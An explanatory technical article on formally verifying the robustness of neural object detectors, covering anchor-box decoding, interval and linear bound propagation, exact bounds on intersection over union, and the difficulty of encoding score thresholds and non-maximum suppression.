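# Formal robustness verification of single-stage and two-stage object detectors

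## How object detectors work and what a verifier has to prove

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a score and a class label such as "dog" or "runway". Nearly all current detectors are neural networks. A small change in the image, such as slightly more glare, can make a detector miss an object or put the box in the wrong place, which matters if a car or a landing aircraft relies on it. Formal robustness verification tries to rule out such failures by proving that the detector returns the right box for a given image and every altered version of it within a stated limit. Most work on neural network verification concerns image classifiers, which output one label for the whole image. Detectors have more parts, several of which are hard to reason about mathematically.

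### One image through a single-stage detector

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) contrasts one-stage detectors such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), which prioritize speed, with two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which propose regions before classifying them. YOLOv2, the second of many YOLO versions, is a good example because its output is small enough to count.

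Suppose the image is a photograph of a dog, 416 by 416 pixels, the input size that Redmon and Farhadi (2016) chose for this network in *YOLO9000*. The image first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that slide the same small filters across the whole picture and together shrink it by a factor of 32 in each direction. The output is a grid of 13 by 13 cells, each holding a long vector of numbers about its part of the image. Redmon and Farhadi wanted an odd number of cells per side so that a single cell sits in the middle, where large objects tend to be.

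A last layer turns the vector in each cell into 125 numbers, which describe five boxes at 25 numbers apiece. The cell does not draw these boxes from scratch. It starts from five anchor boxes, fixed reference shapes that Redmon and Farhadi found by clustering the true boxes in their training data. For each anchor the network outputs four offsets that shift and rescale it, one number that becomes the confidence score (how likely the box is to hold an object), and 20 class scores, one for each class in the PASCAL VOC dataset. The offsets $t_x, t_y, t_w, t_h$ give the centre, width and height of the box as follows:

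$$b_x = \sigma(t_x) + c_x, \quad b_y = \sigma(t_y) + c_y, \quad b_w = p_w e^{t_w}, \quad b_h = p_h e^{t_h}$$

Here $(c_x, c_y)$ is the top left corner of the cell, $p_w$ and $p_h$ are the width and height of the anchor, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and so keeps the box's centre inside its cell. All lengths are in cells of 32 pixels. If the dog is in the middle of the photograph, its cell is number 6 in both directions, counting from zero. With $t_x = 0$, the centre is at 6.5 cells, or pixel 208. With an anchor three cells wide and $t_w = 0.2$, the box is $3e^{0.2} \approx 3.66$ cells wide, or about 117 pixels.

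That makes 845 boxes for a photograph of one dog, and nearly all of them are useless. Other detectors produce far more. SSD, the "Single Shot MultiBox Detector", attaches its reference boxes to several grids of different resolution, using coarse grids for large objects and fine grids for small ones (*SSD*, 2015). Its standard version outputs 8,732 boxes per image, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Aerial Multi-Label Pedestrian Detection* (2018). YOLOv3 also uses multiple grids, at three scales with three boxes per cell, and *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019) reports that it outputs 120,960 boxes for a 1024 by 1920 pixel image.

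Two steps reduce these candidate boxes to a usable list. First, the detector discards every box whose confidence score falls below a fixed threshold. Then non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicate boxes for the same object. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, attribute the duplicates to training, which usually matches several predicted boxes to the same true object and so rewards the network for finding it more than once. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives NMS as the final step in both single-stage and two-stage detectors.

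NMS needs a measure of how much two boxes overlap. That measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B| - |A \cap B|}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and disjoint boxes an IoU of 0. If one slides a copy of a box sideways by a third of its width, the IoU with the original is already down to 0.5. Greedy NMS then runs like this:

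1. Take the highest-scoring box that remains and move it to the output list.
2. Delete every remaining box of the same class whose IoU with it reaches the overlap limit.
3. Go back to step 1 until no boxes remain.

An engineer chooses the limits. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026), a verification method for detectors with anchor boxes, uses a score threshold of 0.15 and an overlap limit of 0.5 for its SSD model. At that overlap limit, the detector keeps only one of two dog boxes if their IoU is 0.51, but keeps both if it is 0.49.

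A two-stage detector splits the work between two networks that share a backbone. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the first network scores nine anchor boxes at each of about 2,400 positions and passes on about 300 region proposals, which are candidate boxes that may hold an object of any kind. The second network uses the image features inside each proposal to assign a class and correct the box.

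### The verification problem

A verification problem has three ingredients: a network, a perturbation set and a property. The perturbation set contains all the altered versions of one image that the proof must cover. For a brightness change of at most $\varepsilon$ it is

$$S = \{\, I + \delta \;:\; -\varepsilon \le \delta \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $I$ is the original image and the same $\delta$ goes onto every pixel. The property is a condition on the output. The verifier has to show that the condition holds for every image in $S$, and since $\delta$ can take infinitely many values, testing a thousand or a million of them does not settle the matter. A single image in $S$ that breaks the condition is a counterexample and settles it the other way. Brückner and colleagues show one for a YOLOv3 model that looks for runways: on the original photograph the predicted box has an IoU of 0.89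 with the true one, and on the perturbed photograph 0.11.

For each image and perturbation set, the verifier returns "robust", "not robust", or "undecided". A verifier is sound if it never returns "robust" when the perturbation set contains a counterexample. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "robust" or "not robust". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "undecided" is sound. Even a complete verifier leaves some cases undecided in practice, because completeness doesn't limit how long an answer takes and real runs have a time limit.

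Each verdict also applies to only one image. If a verifier proves the detector robust on 48 of 50 test images, it has proved 48 separate theorems, none of which covers the next photograph the camera takes.

### Bounding what a network can output

Verifiers reach "robust" by computing limits on the outputs that hold across the whole perturbation set. The simplest way is interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network, layer by layer. Take a neuron that reads two pixels and computes

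$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$$

where ReLU is the activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. On the original image $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, so the neuron outputs 0.2. Now let the brightness vary by up to 0.1 either way. Then $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4. For the lower limit IBP combines the smallest $x_1$ with the largest $x_2$, because $x_2$ has a negative weight, and gets $0.8 - 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$. For the upper limit it gets $1.2 - 0.2 - 0.5 = 0.5$. After the ReLU the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5, and the next layer starts from those two numbers.

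The limits are correct but too wide. A brightness change moves both pixels together, so a dark $x_1$ never occurs with a bright $x_2$, and the true range is 0.1 to 0.3. If the property required an output above 0.05, IBP could not prove it, even though it is true. The excess width is small for one neuron, but it builds up across a detector's many layers.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss because it tracks how each number depends on the input. In the example, the quantity inside the ReLU is $2(0.5 + \delta) - (0.3 + \delta) - 0.5 = 0.2 + \delta$, which gives the exact range. The method approximates only where the input of a ReLU can have either sign. If $\delta$ instead runs from $-0.3$ to $0.1$, then $z = 0.2 + \delta$ runs from $-0.1$ to $0.3$, and the ReLU has a kink inside that range. The verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines, $0.75z + 0.075$ from above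 and $\alpha z$ from below, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. CROWN, the best-known form of the method, starts from the output and substitutes such lines backwards through the layers until it has a linear expression in the input alone. Simple arithmetic then gives the minimum of that expression over a box of inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier of this family, compares the running time of one such pass to that of an ordinary backward gradient pass.

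When the bounding lines are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into parts, a method called branch and bound. In the example, cutting the brightness range at $\delta = -0.2$ gives a darker part where the neuron outputs zero and a brighter part where it outputs exactly $0.2 + \delta$, so neither part needs an approximation. If every part passes, the whole perturbation set passes. Li and colleagues describe runs in which a GPU handles tens of thousands of parts at the same time. The verifier can split the range of an input, as here, or split on a neuron, with one case for each sign of its ReLU input. Brückner and colleagues recommend splitting inputs when the problem has few input dimensions and splitting on neurons when it has many. Either way, the number of open cases can double with each round of splitting, and working through them takes most of the computing time on a hard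 verification problem.

Li and colleagues describe the usual verification pipeline. The verifier first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, which is quick when one is easy to find. If it finds none, it tries a single pass of bound propagation, and it uses branch and bound only if that pass is inconclusive.

### Why a detector is harder than a classifier

A ten-class classifier is robust if the score of the right class stays above the other nine. This condition involves nine linear differences between outputs, which linear bound propagation handles well. The YOLOv2 network in the dog example has 21,125 outputs, and no single output gives the dog's position.

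The verifier has to propagate bounds on the offsets through the logistic function and the exponential that give the box's position and size, and then through the maxima, minima, products and division in the IoU. Small errors in the bounds grow along the way. For example, if the bounds let $t_w$ rise by 0.69 above its value on the original image, the box may become twice as wide, and its IoU with a true box that it had matched perfectly falls to one half, even if nothing else changes. alpha-beta-CROWN supports exponentials, logistic functions, division, maxima and minima, but each step adds slack. Brückner and colleagues judge that earlier verifiers either lacked support for these parts of a detector or bounded them loosely. Bounding the IoU more tightly is a research problem in itself.

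The selection step is also hard to verify, because the box a detector reports may come from a different anchor on each perturbed image, whereas a classifier's outputs always represent the same classes. Brückner and colleagues give the example of one box with a score between 0.5 and 0.9 and another with a score between 0.7 and 0.8. Either could score higher, so the verifier has to check both, and with loose bounds there may be dozens of such candidates. NMS adds to the difficulty because it is a loop outside the network in which each pass depends on the result of the previous one. A tiny change in one score can change which box survives and make the reported position jump.

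The property to be proved also depends on how much overlap counts as correct. The common threshold, an IoU of 0.5, is lenient, so a proof at that threshold still allows a box that is visibly off. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) reports an average precision of 57.9 for its largest model at 0.5 and 34.4 at 0.75, and cites a finding that people have trouble telling an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye.

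### Three properties that go by the name "robust detection"

Papers on detector verification all claim to prove robustness, but they prove it of different things.

The most limited claim is a condition on the raw output tensor, the block of numbers the network outputs before any box arithmetic or deletion. For example, the condition might be that the third anchor in the middle cell keeps a confidence score above the threshold and that "dog" remains its highest class score. An ordinary classifier verifier can check such a condition without modification. The detection benchmarks at VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, are of this kind. Brückner and colleagues point out that the benchmark queries concern particular anchor boxes and class predictions and do not cover the rest of the pipeline. Such a proof is sound, but the detector could still miss the dog. The box may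 drift off the animal if the condition doesn't constrain the offsets, and NMS may delete the box because a neighbouring one with a worse position now scores higher.

A stronger property requires that, on every image in the perturbation set, whichever box scores highest has the right class, a high enough score and a large enough IoU with the true box. *IoUCert* aims to prove this property. It collects every box that could score highest on some image in the set and reports "robust" only if all of them meet these three conditions.

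The full property applies to the list of boxes left after NMS. Brückner and colleagues define it for any number of objects. The list must contain exactly as many boxes as there are objects in the image, and each object must have a box with the right class, a high enough score and enough overlap. This rules out phantom objects as well as missed ones, so the property is the closest of these to what a driver or pilot would mean by a working detector.

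Checking only the highest-scoring box covers the whole output of a detector that returns one box, but only part of the output of a detector that returns every box left after NMS. Brückner and colleagues, whose own SSD model returns one box, argue that for images with a single object one may check the highest-scoring box "without loss of generality". NMS never deletes that box, so if the final list is correct, the top box is correct too. But a correct top box doesn't guarantee a correct list, because a detector can put its highest-scoring box on the runway and a lower-scoring one on a nearby road.

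A condition on the raw output could in principle also determine the final list. It would have to keep one correct box above the score threshold and every other box below it, so that NMS had nothing to delete. Few detectors would satisfy this condition even on the unperturbed image, because duplicate boxes around a real object tend to score well too.

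## Bounding the box coordinates and their overlap with the true box

A detector's regression head outputs the box coordinates as four numbers for each predicted box. Bound propagation handles these numbers like any other neurons, so one pass through the network gives a lower and an upper limit for each. In the simplest test networks, the four numbers describe the box directly. In SSD and YOLO, they are offsets from which the detector computes a centre, a width and a height. In both cases, the verifier must turn the limits on the four numbers into one statement about how well the predicted box fits the true box.

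A specification could avoid intersection over union (IoU) by requiring every edge to stay within a fixed distance of the true one, such as two pixels. An ordinary verifier can check this easily when the network outputs the edges, because each requirement then concerns a single output. But the IoU that this rule guarantees depends on the object's size. It is at least 0.92 for an object 100 pixels wide and high, but only 0.36 for one 10 pixels wide and high. The rule would also reject a box around the smaller object if one edge were three pixels too far out and the other three were correct, although the IoU would still be 0.77. The methods below therefore bound the IoU itself. They treat the true box as fixed, assuming that noise or a change of brightness doesn't move the object.

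### Why IoU is hard to bound

The rectangle that two boxes share runs from the larger of their left edges to the smaller of their right edges, and likewise vertically. With these maxima and minima, and the products and division that follow, the IoU has an awkward shape even when only one edge moves. Let the true box have corners (0,0) and (10,10), and let the predicted box match it except for its left edge, at $x_1$. Then

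$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{10}{10 - x_1} \;\text{ for } x_1 \le 0, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{10 - x_1}{10} \;\text{ for } 0 \le x_1 \le 10.$$

The IoU rises from 0.5 at $x_1 = -10$ to 1 at $x_1 = 0$, then falls back to 0.5 at $x_1 = 5$. The rising part is convex (it bends upwards), but the peak is concave because the slope drops there from 0.1 to −0.1.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification for Object Detection* that IoU is not convex, concave or piecewise linear. Any of these properties would make it easier to bound. If IoU were concave, its minimum would be at a corner of the input range, and if it were piecewise linear, the verifier could split it into exact cases, as with a ReLU. It would also help if IoU only rose or only fell in each coordinate, because the verifier could then evaluate it at the ends of the intervals.

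The obvious fallback is interval arithmetic, which bounds each operation in turn. Cohen and colleagues use it as their baseline and call it Vanilla_IoU. Suppose the network predicts the true box exactly on the original image, and over the perturbation set each corner coordinate can move by up to 1. The left and top edges then lie between −1 and 1, and the right and bottom edges between 9 and 11. The baseline proceeds as follows:

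1. The predicted box has an area between $8 \times 8 = 64$ and $12 \times 12 = 144$.
2. The shared rectangle starts between 0 and 1 and ends between 9 and 10 in each direction, so its area lies between 64 and 100.
3. The union is the true area plus the predicted area minus the shared area. Its lower limit is $100 + 64 - 100 = 64$ and its upper limit $100 + 144 - 64 = 180$.
4. The IoU is at least $64/180 \approx 0.36$.

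The same calculation gives an upper limit of $100/64 \approx 1.56$, which no IoU can reach. The lower limit is just as unrealistic. It combines the shared area of an 8 by 8 box with the predicted area of a 12 by 12 box, and the network can't predict both at once. At a threshold of 0.5 the baseline proves nothing here. (In the formula for the last step, the March 2024 version of the paper has plus signs in front of the shared area. The numbers above follow the subtraction rule that the same paper lists.)

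### Adding the overlap test to the network

The baseline fails because it does not account for the two areas belonging to the same box. Linear bound propagation is designed to track such dependencies, but it needs the IoU to be part of the network. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) adds the IoU as extra layers after the original output and leaves the original layers unchanged. The paper's networks output the top left corner, height and width of one box. The new layers compute the overlap's width and height from maxima and minima, multiply them to get the overlap area $A_I$, and compute the area of the union $A_U$.

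To avoid the division, the last layer doesn't compute the IoU. For a threshold $\tau$ it computes

$$z = A_I - \tau A_U,$$

which is positive exactly when $A_I / A_U > \tau$, since the union has a positive area. The property to prove is now $z > 0$, a condition on a single neuron that a standard verifier accepts.

Removing the division gives tighter results only when the verifier uses linear bounds. With plain intervals, the check on $z$ has the same outcome as the check on the quotient, because the smallest shared area exceeds $\tau$ times the largest union exactly when their ratio exceeds $\tau$. For the intervals from the example and $\tau = 0.5$, the lower limit on $z$ is $64 - 0.5 \times 180 = -26$, so the check still fails. The test that Elboher and colleagues describe as linear is linear in the two areas, but each area is the product of two side lengths that both vary with the image,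 so the verifier has to enclose these products between linear functions.

In the example, let $w$ and $h$ be the width and height of the predicted box, each between 8 and 12, and let $w_I$ and $h_I$ be those of the shared rectangle, each between 8 and 10. Since $(w_I - 8)(h_I - 8)$ and $(12 - w)(h - 8)$ can't be negative,

$$A_I \ge 8w_I + 8h_I - 64, \qquad wh \le 8w + 12h - 96.$$

Straight lines under the minimum and over the maximum give $w_I \ge 4 + w/2$, and likewise $h_I \ge 4 + h/2$. With $\tau = 0.5$ and a true area of 100, $z$ equals $1.5A_I - 0.5wh - 50$. Substituting the bounds gives

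$$z \ge 2w - 2 \ge 14.$$

This proves the threshold, and the limit is exact because a centred 8 by 8 box has $z = 64 - 50 = 14$. The linear bounds succeed because $w$ stands for the same width in both areas, so it can't be small in one and large in the other. In a real run, the verifier continues substituting backwards through the detector to the pixels, so the bounds can account for cases where a brighter image makes a box both wider and shorter.

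However, linear bounds on a product loosen quickly as the ranges of its factors grow. The error of the bound on $wh$ can reach the product of the two ranges, which is 16 in the example, so doubling both ranges quadruples the maximum error. If each coordinate can move by 1.4 instead of 1, the true minimum of the IoU is still 0.52, but the corresponding linear bounds only give $z \ge -3.76$. A verifier that averages the two available upper bounds on $wh$ would still succeed, but one that picks the wrong bound has to split the problem.

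Brückner and colleagues say that this encoding gives loose bounds on maxima, minima and division. The formulation above contains no division, and the complaint about loose bounds applies more to its products. Brückner and colleagues cite the paper under an earlier title, *Formal Verification of Object Detection*.

A correct detection also needs the right class. Elboher and colleagues define three kinds of failure: misdetection (no predicted box overlaps the object enough), misclassification, and overdetection (a box where there is no object). With exactly one true box and one predicted box, overdetection coincides with misdetection. To rule out misclassification as well, their algorithm runs one query about the overlap and one about the class, and reports "robust" only if both succeed. Checking the two conditions separately is equivalent to checking them together, since both must hold on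 every image in the perturbation set. A counterexample to either query disproves robustness. If the results are inconclusive, the algorithm doubles the time limit and tries again. Elboher and colleagues restrict the method to one object because they don't formalize the steps that reduce many boxes to a few.

### Exact extremes over corner intervals

Cohen and colleagues' method, first called IBP IoU and later VerifIoU, uses an existing verifier to compute an interval for each corner coordinate. It then finds the smallest and largest IoU over all boxes in those intervals, without bounding the individual operations in the IoU formula. This works because, as long as the boxes overlap, moving an edge towards the corresponding true edge raises the IoU and moving it away lowers it, wherever the other three edges are.

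If the predicted box's left edge lies outside the true box, moving it right removes area that the boxes don't share, so the union shrinks, the shared area stays the same, and the IoU rises. If the edge lies inside the true box, moving it further right reduces the shared area. The union may also shrink, when the predicted box is taller than the shared rectangle, but Cohen and colleagues show from the partial derivatives that the loss in shared area always outweighs this, so the IoU falls.

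The IoU is largest when each edge of the box is as close to the true edge as its interval allows. For the smallest IoU, only the $2^4 = 16$ boxes with every edge at an end of its interval need to be checked. The IoU has a single peak along each coordinate, so starting from any box in the intervals, each edge in turn can move to one end of its interval without raising the IoU.

In the example each direction has three distinct outcomes. The box can shrink to a width of 8, all of it shared, shift by 1 so that it shares 9 of its 10 units, or grow to 12 and share 10. The 16 boxes then reduce to six cases:

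| One direction | Other direction | Shared area | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shrunk | shrunk | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| shrunk | shifted | 72 | 108 | 0.67 |
| shifted | shifted | 81 | 119 | 0.68 |
| shrunk | grown | 80 | 116 | 0.69 |
| shifted | grown | 90 | 130 | 0.69 |
| grown | grown | 100 | 144 | 0.69 |

The exact minimum overlap is 0.64, so this method proves that the overlap meets a threshold of 0.5. Bounding each operation separately, starting from the same four intervals, gives a lower bound of only 0.36, which is too low to prove this.

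Implementations should follow the text of the March 2024 version rather than its displayed formula. The text places the minimum IoU at one of the vertices. Read literally, the formula compares only two boxes, one with all four coordinates at their lower ends and one with all four at their upper ends. In the example, both are shifted boxes, so a verifier built on the formula would be unsound: it would return 0.68 although the network could predict a box with an IoU of 0.64.

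If the intervals for the left and right edges touch or overlap, they include boxes of zero width, so the smallest IoU is zero. The same applies to the top and bottom edges. This happens easily with small objects, since an uncertainty of five pixels per edge is enough to reduce a ten-pixel-wide box to zero width.

### From offsets to boxes in SSD and YOLO

The exact bounds fit networks that output corner coordinates. Anchor-based detectors output offsets, and the conversion brings in the exponential and logistic functions. Brückner and colleagues give these formulas for the horizontal centre and the width, with matching ones for the vertical centre and the height:

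| Detector | Horizontal centre | Width |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | $p_x + v_1 p_w t_x$ | $p_w e^{v_2 t_w}$ |
| YOLOv2 | $s\,(\sigma(t_x) + c_x)$ | $s\,p_w e^{t_w}$ |
| YOLOv3 | $s\,(2\sigma(t_x) - 0.5 + c_x)$ | $s\,p_w (2\sigma(t_w))^2$ |

The symbols have the same meanings as in the YOLOv2 dog example, and $p_x$ is the centre of the anchor, $s$ is a scale factor, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are constants. The YOLOv3 row describes the implementation that Brückner and colleagues trained, in which the scale also depends on which grid predicts the box. The changed centre formula lets a box centre lie up to half a cell outside its cell, which avoids problems with objects near a cell boundary. The width can't exceed four times the anchor's width, whereas the exponential in YOLOv2 has no upper limit.

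One approach is to compute intervals for the centre and size, convert them to intervals for the corners, and apply the exact bounds of Cohen and colleagues. The first step loses no precision, because an exponential or logistic function maps the ends of an interval to the ends of the result. The second step does lose precision. The left edge is the centre minus half the width, and the right edge is the centre plus half the width, but separate corner intervals ignore this shared dependence. They can therefore include boxes that no centre and width in the original intervals would produce.

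Suppose the true box is again (0,0,10,10), each centre coordinate lies between 4.9 and 5.1, and the width and height lie between 8 and 12. With a YOLOv2 anchor ten units wide, this range of widths corresponds to an offset between about −0.22 and 0.18. The smallest box the detector can predict is 8 by 8. It fits inside the true box wherever its centre lies in the allowed range, so its IoU is 0.64, and every larger box has a higher IoU. Bounding each edge separately gives a looser bound. The left edge lies between $4.9 - 6 = -1.1$ and $5.1 - 4 = 1.1$, and the right edge between 8.9 and 11.1. These intervals allow a box that runs from 1.1 to 8.9 in both directions, with sides of only 7.8 and an IoU of $7.8^2/100 \approx 0.61$.

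No possible box has its left edge at 1.1 and its right edge at 8.9, because both edges require a width of 8, but the first requires a centre at 5.1 and the second a centre at 4.9. Corner intervals underestimate the smallest possible width by the full range of the centre coordinate, which is 0.2 here. The loss of precision is minor when the centre hardly moves, but it can change a verdict when the whole box slides. If the width and height are fixed at 10 and each centre coordinate varies between 3.5 and 6.5, the true minimum overlap is 0.57. The corner intervals give 0.49 because they include a box with sides of 7.

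### The substitution in IoUCert

Brückner and colleagues keep the connection between the edges. Instead of bounding the corners separately, they search over the corners but take the constraints from the offsets. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the left and right edges, and $b_x$ and $b_w$ for the centre and width, with a line below or above for their limits. The horizontal constraints are

$$2\underline{b_x} \le x_1 + x_2 \le 2\overline{b_x}, \qquad \underline{b_w} \le x_2 - x_1 \le \overline{b_w},$$

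and the vertical ones have the same form. The function to minimize or maximize is now simply the IoU of a box given by its corners. The exponential and logistic functions have moved into the four limits, where the verifier only has to evaluate them, and it no longer needs straight lines to approximate them.

The substitution requires the conversion from offsets to corners to be injective, meaning that different offsets always give different boxes. Brückner and colleagues show this for all three detectors by proving that each formula in the table strictly increases with its offset when the anchor sizes, scale factors and constants are positive. Because of this increase, the ends of an offset interval give the ends of the width interval, so the limits are exact. Each formula also contains only one offset. If the width depended on $t_x$ as well, the set of possible boxes would no longer have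 this simple description.

In the plane with axes $x_1$ and $x_2$, the constraints form a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees, and the corner intervals form the smallest upright rectangle around it. For centres between 4.9 and 5.1 and widths between 8 and 12, the tilted rectangle covers only about a sixth of the upright one, and the rest contains boxes that the detector cannot predict.

The extremes of the IoU over the tilted rectangle must lie among 13 points:

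- its four corners
- the eight points where its four border lines cross the lines $x_1 = g_1$ and $x_2 = g_2$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ as the left and right edges of the true box
- the point $(g_1, g_2)$, where both predicted edges are correct

To see why these suffice, suppose first that, with the vertical edges fixed, the best or worst pair $(x_1, x_2)$ lies inside the region and isn't $(g_1, g_2)$. Then at least one edge differs from the true edge. Moving that edge slightly towards the true one raises the IoU, and moving it slightly away lowers it. Both moves stay inside the region, so the pair was neither the best nor the worst. The only interior candidate is therefore $(g_1, g_2)$.

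Now suppose the pair lies on a border, where either the centre or the width is constant. The lines $x_1 = g_1$ and $x_2 = g_2$ cut the border into segments. On each segment where the boxes overlap, the shared area and the union are linear functions of the position along it. Since the union is positive, their ratio, the IoU, either rises, falls, or stays constant throughout the segment. Its minimum and maximum therefore occur at the segment's ends, which are all on the list. Brückner and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the signs of the derivatives, after correcting errors in the derivative formulas of Cohen and colleagues. The crossings need to be on the list because the IoU has a kink at the true edges, so its derivative doesn't exist there. Cohen and colleagues list that derivative as zero, which Brückner and colleagues also correct.

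The same argument applies vertically, so the extreme IoU occurs at one of $13 \times 13 = 169$ boxes, each combining one of 13 horizontal pairs with one of 13 vertical pairs. The algorithm discards boxes that violate a constraint or have a side of zero or negative length, and computes the IoU of the rest. In the example, nine of the 13 pairs in each direction satisfy the constraints, which leaves 81 boxes with IoUs from 0.64 to 1. Each predicted box needs at most 169 checks, regardless of the network's size, and IoUCert repeats these checks for each predicted box that could have the highest score.

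A "robust" verdict requires checking even fewer boxes. With the vertical coordinates fixed, the pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ that satisfy $A_I - \tau A_U \ge 0$ form a convex set, so if the four corners of the tilted rectangle satisfy the inequality, every point inside does too. The 16 combinations of horizontal and vertical corners therefore determine the lower limit on IoU, as with corner intervals. The other 153 boxes matter for the upper limit, and the verifier reports "not robust" when that limit is below the threshold.

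### What the exact bounds still leave out

Brückner and colleagues call their bounds optimal, which is true for a given interval on each offset but not for the set of boxes that the network can output. Their IoU layer receives only the four intervals, so it can't account for how the offsets vary together. Suppose the predicted box matches a 10 by 10 true box. Brightening the image makes the predicted box wider and shorter, up to 12 by 8, darkening it does the opposite, and the centre stays fixed. The IoU never falls below 0.69. But the intervals for width and height both run from 8 to 12, so they include an 8 by 8 box, and the lower bound is 0.64.

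The appended layers of Elboher and colleagues can preserve this connection, but they require approximating the products. Neither approach always gives tighter bounds. When perturbations are small, the approximation loosens the bounds only slightly, so preserving the connection through the network may matter more, but the approximation becomes the bigger problem when perturbations are large. Branch and bound helps in both cases.

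Tighter IoU bounds do not always make verification faster. On an SSD model, Brückner and colleagues measure intervals more than 50 percent tighter than those of Cohen and colleagues, but verification takes about as long with either method. The tighter bounds save time by avoiding some splits, but they take longer to compute.

The newest YOLO version that Brückner and colleagues consider is YOLOv3. They say later versions contain components that remain very hard for current verifiers, including attention layers and anchor-free heads. An attention layer multiplies features by weights that the network computes from the same image, so both factors vary over the perturbation set. The same is true of the width and height multiplied to get a box's area, but an attention layer has far more such products. An anchor-free head predicts a box without starting from a reference shape, so the formulas in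 the table don't cover it.

They don't explain which part of an anchor-free head causes the difficulty, and it may not be the IoU. Some anchor-free detectors predict the distances from a grid point to the four edges of the box. Each edge depends on only one distance, so converting distance intervals to corner intervals loses no precision, and the 16 boxes of Cohen and colleagues would give the exact minimum IoU. For such a head, the difficulty would have to come from how the network computes the distances or from the rest of the detector.

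## Encoding score thresholds and non-maximum suppression

The bounds on IoU apply to one predicted box at a time, but whether that box reaches the final list depends on the score threshold and on non-maximum suppression (NMS). The threshold is easy to encode because it concerns one score per box. A box always passes the threshold if the lower bound on its score is at or above it, and never passes if the upper bound is below it. Otherwise the verifier can't assume either outcome. When the score comes from a logistic function, the condition is linear in the raw output, since a score is at least 0.25 exactly when the raw output is at least $\ln(1/3) \approx -1.10$.

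The YOLO benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a score threshold but leaves out non-maximum suppression (NMS). A verifier solves an instance by proving that, on every perturbed image, at least one box predicts the same object with a score above a preset threshold. NMS is much harder to encode and could still delete that box.

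### How two scores can change the whole list

Suppose two dogs stand side by side in a photograph, one partly in front of the other. Their true boxes are 10 units wide and high and equally far up the image. One runs from 0 to 10 horizontally and the other from 6 to 16. The detector predicts box A exactly on the left dog, box C exactly on the right dog, and box B between them, from 3 to 13. B has an IoU of $70/130 \approx 0.54$ with each of the others, while A and C have an IoU of only 0.25. With an overlap limit of 0.5, the result depends on whether A or B scores higher:

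| Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | What NMS does | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 | keeps A, deletes B, keeps C | A and C |
| 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.60 | keeps B, deletes A and C | B |

Changing two scores by 0.01 replaces two perfect boxes with one that straddles both dogs. C disappears although its own score and position stay the same. If a correct detection requires an IoU of 0.7, the detector now misses both dogs.

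A verifier computes an interval for each score instead of a single value. If box A scores between 0.75 and 0.85 and box B between 0.74 and 0.84, either could rank first, so the verifier has to account for both orders. Ten boxes whose score intervals all share a common range can be ranked in any of $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders. The overlap between two predicted boxes also varies over the perturbation set, so the verifier may not be able to determine whether one would delete the other, even when their order is known. The 845 boxes of the YOLOv2 network form 356,590 pairs.

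One could try to append NMS to the network as extra layers, as Elboher and colleagues do with the IoU. Gilg and colleagues write a deletion as multiplying the lower-ranked box's score by a factor that is 1 if the overlap is below the limit and 0 if the overlap reaches it. Straight lines cannot follow this jump. If the limit is 0.5, for example, and the overlap can be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51, the bounding lines must allow both values at the limit, so they show almost nothing about whether the box is kept. That uncertainty carries over into every later pass of the loop. *VerifIoU* (2024), a version of Cohen and colleagues' paper under its later title, lists NMS as future work.

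### Checking every box that could score highest

When an image contains a single object, a verifier can avoid encoding the NMS loop. Greedy NMS moves the highest-scoring box to the output list first and never removes boxes from that list. If the top box passes the score threshold and is correct on every perturbed image, the final list always contains a correct box, so the verifier doesn't need to compare predicted boxes for overlap.

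To find which boxes could have the highest score, Brückner and colleagues take the highest lower bound on any score and keep each box whose upper bound exceeds it. In their example, one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, so the highest lower bound is 0.7 and both boxes are candidates. A third box with a score between 0.3 and 0.65 would drop out, since the second box always scores higher. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix also keeps boxes whose upper bound equals the highest lower bound. An implementation should do the same, because such a box can tie for first place.

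The highest lower bound can also be used to check the score threshold. In the example, one box always scores at least 0.7, so the top score is never below 0.7, whichever box has it. With a threshold of 0.6, the check succeeds even though the first box's score can fall to 0.5, because at 0.5 it isn't the top box.

IoUCert then bounds the IoU of each candidate with the true box. It reports "robust" if every candidate has the right class and enough overlap, and "not robust" if none does. If the results are mixed, branch and bound splits the perturbation set into smaller parts, which give narrower score intervals and so fewer candidates. Brückner and colleagues suggest counting the candidates first and splitting immediately if there are too many, which avoids computing IoU bounds that are unlikely to lead to a proof.

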